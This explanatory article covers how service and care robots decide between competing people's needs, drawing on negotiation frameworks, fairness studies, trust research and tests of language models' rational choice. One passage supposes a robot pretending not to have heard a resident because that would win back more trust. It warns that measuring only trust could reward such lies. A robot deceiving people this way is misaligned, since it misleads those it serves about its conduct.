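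The designers could also give some arguments higher base scores, such as a caregiver's arguments about health. Civit and colleagues warn that this could favour caregivers and weaken the care recipient's autonomy. Healthcare professionals and care recipients helped choose the arguments, but the researchers did not test the system's decisions with people. The system also can't yet explain its decisions to users or extract new arguments from what they say.

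### A negotiation inside one robot

A robot can look at a dispute from each person's side in turn, instead of weighing reasons in one network. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a shopping mall. It is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy.

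Each user has registered an "ethical profile" in an app, ranking from 1 to 5 how much precedence different people should get. A user's ranks apply to everyone, including that user.

| Who should get precedence | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
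| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot then makes offers on behalf of each person in turn, revealing one more of that person's conditions each time. It accepts for the other person if, by the other person's ranks, the revealed conditions add up to more than all of that person's own conditions. Bob's age is worth 2 to Alice, while her child and her urgency are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf. If it next presents Alice's child as a condition, this is worth 5 by Bob's ranks, compared with 4 for his own age, so the robot accepts on his behalf and stays with Alice. The robot does all of this internally, so neither user learns about the other's conditions.

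The procedure comes from research on bargaining, but nobody here tries to get the best deal for themselves. Unlike with maxsum, the robot doesn't need to know whether Alice's 4 means the same as Bob's 4, because it only compares two totals from the same person's profile.

Adding ranks can still give odd results because a longer list of reasons can win, as with the arguments about the frailty test. Alice ranked health highest, but by her ranks, somebody who is in a hurry and anxious in crowds scores 6 and beats somebody with a health condition, who scores 5.

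If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served. This gives people a reason to misreport their rankings. Suppose Bob had the robot first and Alice interrupted. If Bob claimed to rank elderly people at 5 and people with small children at 1, his side would never accept her claim, and he would keep the robot. The framework assumes that users cooperate, although some emergencies require proof. For example, someone who says they are about to miss a flight may have to scan a boarding pass.

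Reichert and colleagues tested the framework on ten fictional users. They worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 possible pairs, once with each person as the interrupter. The program gave the expected result in all 90 cases, which shows that it follows its rule but not that the rule is a good one. In each pair, the same person won whichever of the two interrupted. A first-come default would have changed the winner, so the test probably included no deadlocks, where the framework is least useful.

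According to the paper's summary, the system responds within 1.5 seconds, but in the detailed results the smallest cases took about 1.0 second and the largest 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, with a few slower exceptions. Starting the software that holds the second user's data took about a second of that time. The largest profiles had 100 ranks each, far more than most people would fill in, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

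The framework handles two people at a time. With three, the robot would have to combine the results of several negotiations, and these could form a cycle, as majority votes can. The tests didn't use a physical robot or real people's profiles, so neither this framework nor the argumentation system has been shown to make decisions that people would accept.

### How people react to unequal help

Other researchers have studied people's reactions directly. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) considered a robot that shares out resources among teammates and learns how skilled each person is by watching how well they do. This is another bandit problem, but here each teammate is an arm that the robot can pull.

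A robot designed only to maximise results would end up giving nearly all the work to the best performer. Claure and colleagues therefore set a minimum rate at which the robot must choose each person. Suppose the care-home robot hands out napkins to fold, and Ana folds 90% of hers properly while Ben manages 60%. Compared with giving Ana all the napkins, guaranteeing Ben a quarter of them lets him take part but lowers the share folded properly by 7.5 percentage points, to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%.

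In a large user study, researchers varied the level of fairness and found that it significantly affected people's trust in the system. A designer who counted only well-folded napkins would miss this effect.

People's judgements can also change within minutes. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (March 2026), Claure, Narcomey and colleagues had 40 people play a version of the video game Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, helped both sides by shooting enemies. Participants earned $10, plus $1 for each of three two-minute rounds in which they beat Shutter.

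Nao helped both players equally in the first round. It favoured one player during the first minute of one later round and the second minute of the other. It favoured the participant in half the sessions and Shutter in the other half. After each round, participants watched a recording and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Nao's support towards them was fair.

| When Nao favoured one player | Rating at the start | After one minute | At the end |
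|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Ratings in the equal round stayed stable and averaged 3.35, compared with 2.34 when the bias came early and 2.63 when it came late. Everybody played the equal round first, so part of that difference could come from the order. But the order can't easily explain why ratings fell just after the bias began, whether that was in the first or second half of the round. When the early bias ended, the average rating rose by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

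So if the care-home robot neglects Eva all morning, treating everyone equally in the afternoon may not change her mind. The study did not test whether extra help would. A robot that follows one of the perpetual voting rules might calculate that it has made up for someone's past losses well before that person feels it has.

In a second study by Claure and colleagues, two people played side by side, each trying to reach their own target score. Participants who expected the robot to be unbiased judged it more harshly when it turned out to be biased. This fits the elevator experiment, in which people accepted an assertive robot more readily if they had been told to expect one. A care home whose robot puts urgent needs first should therefore not tell people that it treats everyone the same.

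### Explanations help, but some choices are hard to forgive

People also care about how a robot treats them when it applies a rule. University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026) reports that, in a study of security robots by Xin Ye and Lionel Robert, clear explanations and consistent enforcement increased trust in robots in positions of authority. The study's full title, which begins *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), mentions "interactional and distributive fairness". Interactional fairness is about how someone treats you and explains things to you, and distributive fairness is about who gets what.

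In the SKEMA interview *Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, the marketing researcher says that people are generally less likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a human. She attributes this largely to their feeling that the robot treats them less fairly. A robot that makes Ben wait may therefore need to explain its decision more carefully than a nurse would.

However, an explanation works less well when the robot has deliberately put something else first. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, participants carried out a simulated military mission with a virtual human or a robot that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

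The researchers measured trust in a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity. Admitting an error restored all three, while explaining a choice restored only trust in the partner's ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

A robot that serves several people often has to make one wait while it helps another. If it tells Eva that it left her waiting because Dev needed his painkillers, she may agree that it is competent but still feel that it doesn't care about her. Pretending that it hadn't heard her would apparently win back more trust, so designers who measure only trust could reward lies. Eva has a better reason to trust the robot if it is consistent, which she can check by seeing whether it also makes Dev wait when she is in pain.

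### Can a language model choose between people?

Language models increasingly plan what robots do. Ng (2026) points out in *Designing for Disagreement* that the model then also influences whom the robot acknowledges, helps first or keeps waiting. The robot can therefore end up with a priority rule that nobody wrote.

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models as decision-makers. It identified 64 elements of rational choice, from simple arithmetic to decisions on behalf of a group, and included multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the 14 models tested. It was excellent at questions up to the difficulty of level-k reasoning, but did no better than guessing when it had to find a best response or do anything harder. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

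The approach is still useful, because Raman and colleagues turn the conditions of economic theory into tests. Designers could test the care-home robot for May's anonymity condition by giving the model the five residents' rankings, then shuffling the names and running it again. If the choice changes, the model is favouring somebody. They could also repeat the test with different subjects, as *STEER* does, since a model that is fair when choosing films may not be when the choice is about medicine.

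Designers have to decide which conditions the robot should meet before they can call a result a mistake. A model may break Arrow's independence condition, for example, but so does the Borda count, a well-known voting rule.

Models can fail even the simplest of these checks, as they did in the medical triage tests that changed only the patient's gender. A model that can calculate the fairest choice from a table of utilities may still judge two people's needs differently when they describe the same symptoms.

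### Flexibility and a rule that people can check

Fixed rules, by contrast, can treat very different cases alike. Under Reichert and colleagues' six headings, the woman at the elevator who is late for dialysis would probably count as a person in urgency with a health condition, but so would somebody with a mild cold who is late for a film. One sentence can be enough for a language model to distinguish them. However, the designers can't list every sentence that people might say to the model, whereas Civit and colleagues could list every combination of their arguments.

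A sensible compromise is to let a language model interpret what people say and let a written rule make the decision. Civit and colleagues suggest that language models could extract arguments from users' words, and their formula would then weigh those arguments. The model could also label each request as an emergency, a care need or a convenience, and the robot could always serve emergencies first. Staff could read and correct the labels.

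This makes bias easier to find but doesn't remove it. If the model labels Eva's headache a convenience and Dev's headache a care need, even a fair rule will put her behind him. But designers can test the labels by swapping names, and anyone can check the rule by reading it.

Ng proposes a way to keep such rules under human control without using the same one everywhere. The organisation that runs the robot approves a short menu of priority rules, such as urgent needs first or order of arrival, and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff choose one rule for a particular shift or place and can't switch too often. Users can't change the rule, because doing so under time pressure could lead to arguments or let some people push others into giving way.

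In Ng's example, a robot at a busy station leaves a tourist who wants directions so that it can help a distressed person who has lost a wallet. It tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will return to him next. He can challenge this decision by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. The robot then briefly explains its decision and can call a member of staff, but the general rule stays the same. It records the rule in force, the delay, the challenge and the result for later review.

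Ng has not tested the design, and suggests comparing it with robots that keep their priorities hidden and with robots that announce them but offer no way to object. People may start to trust an announced rule too much, and some will find it harder than others to object. The tourist can press a button, but a resident who has had a stroke may be unable to reach it or to say what is wrong. So staff in a care home should also review delays that nobody challenged, starting with the residents who wait the longest.
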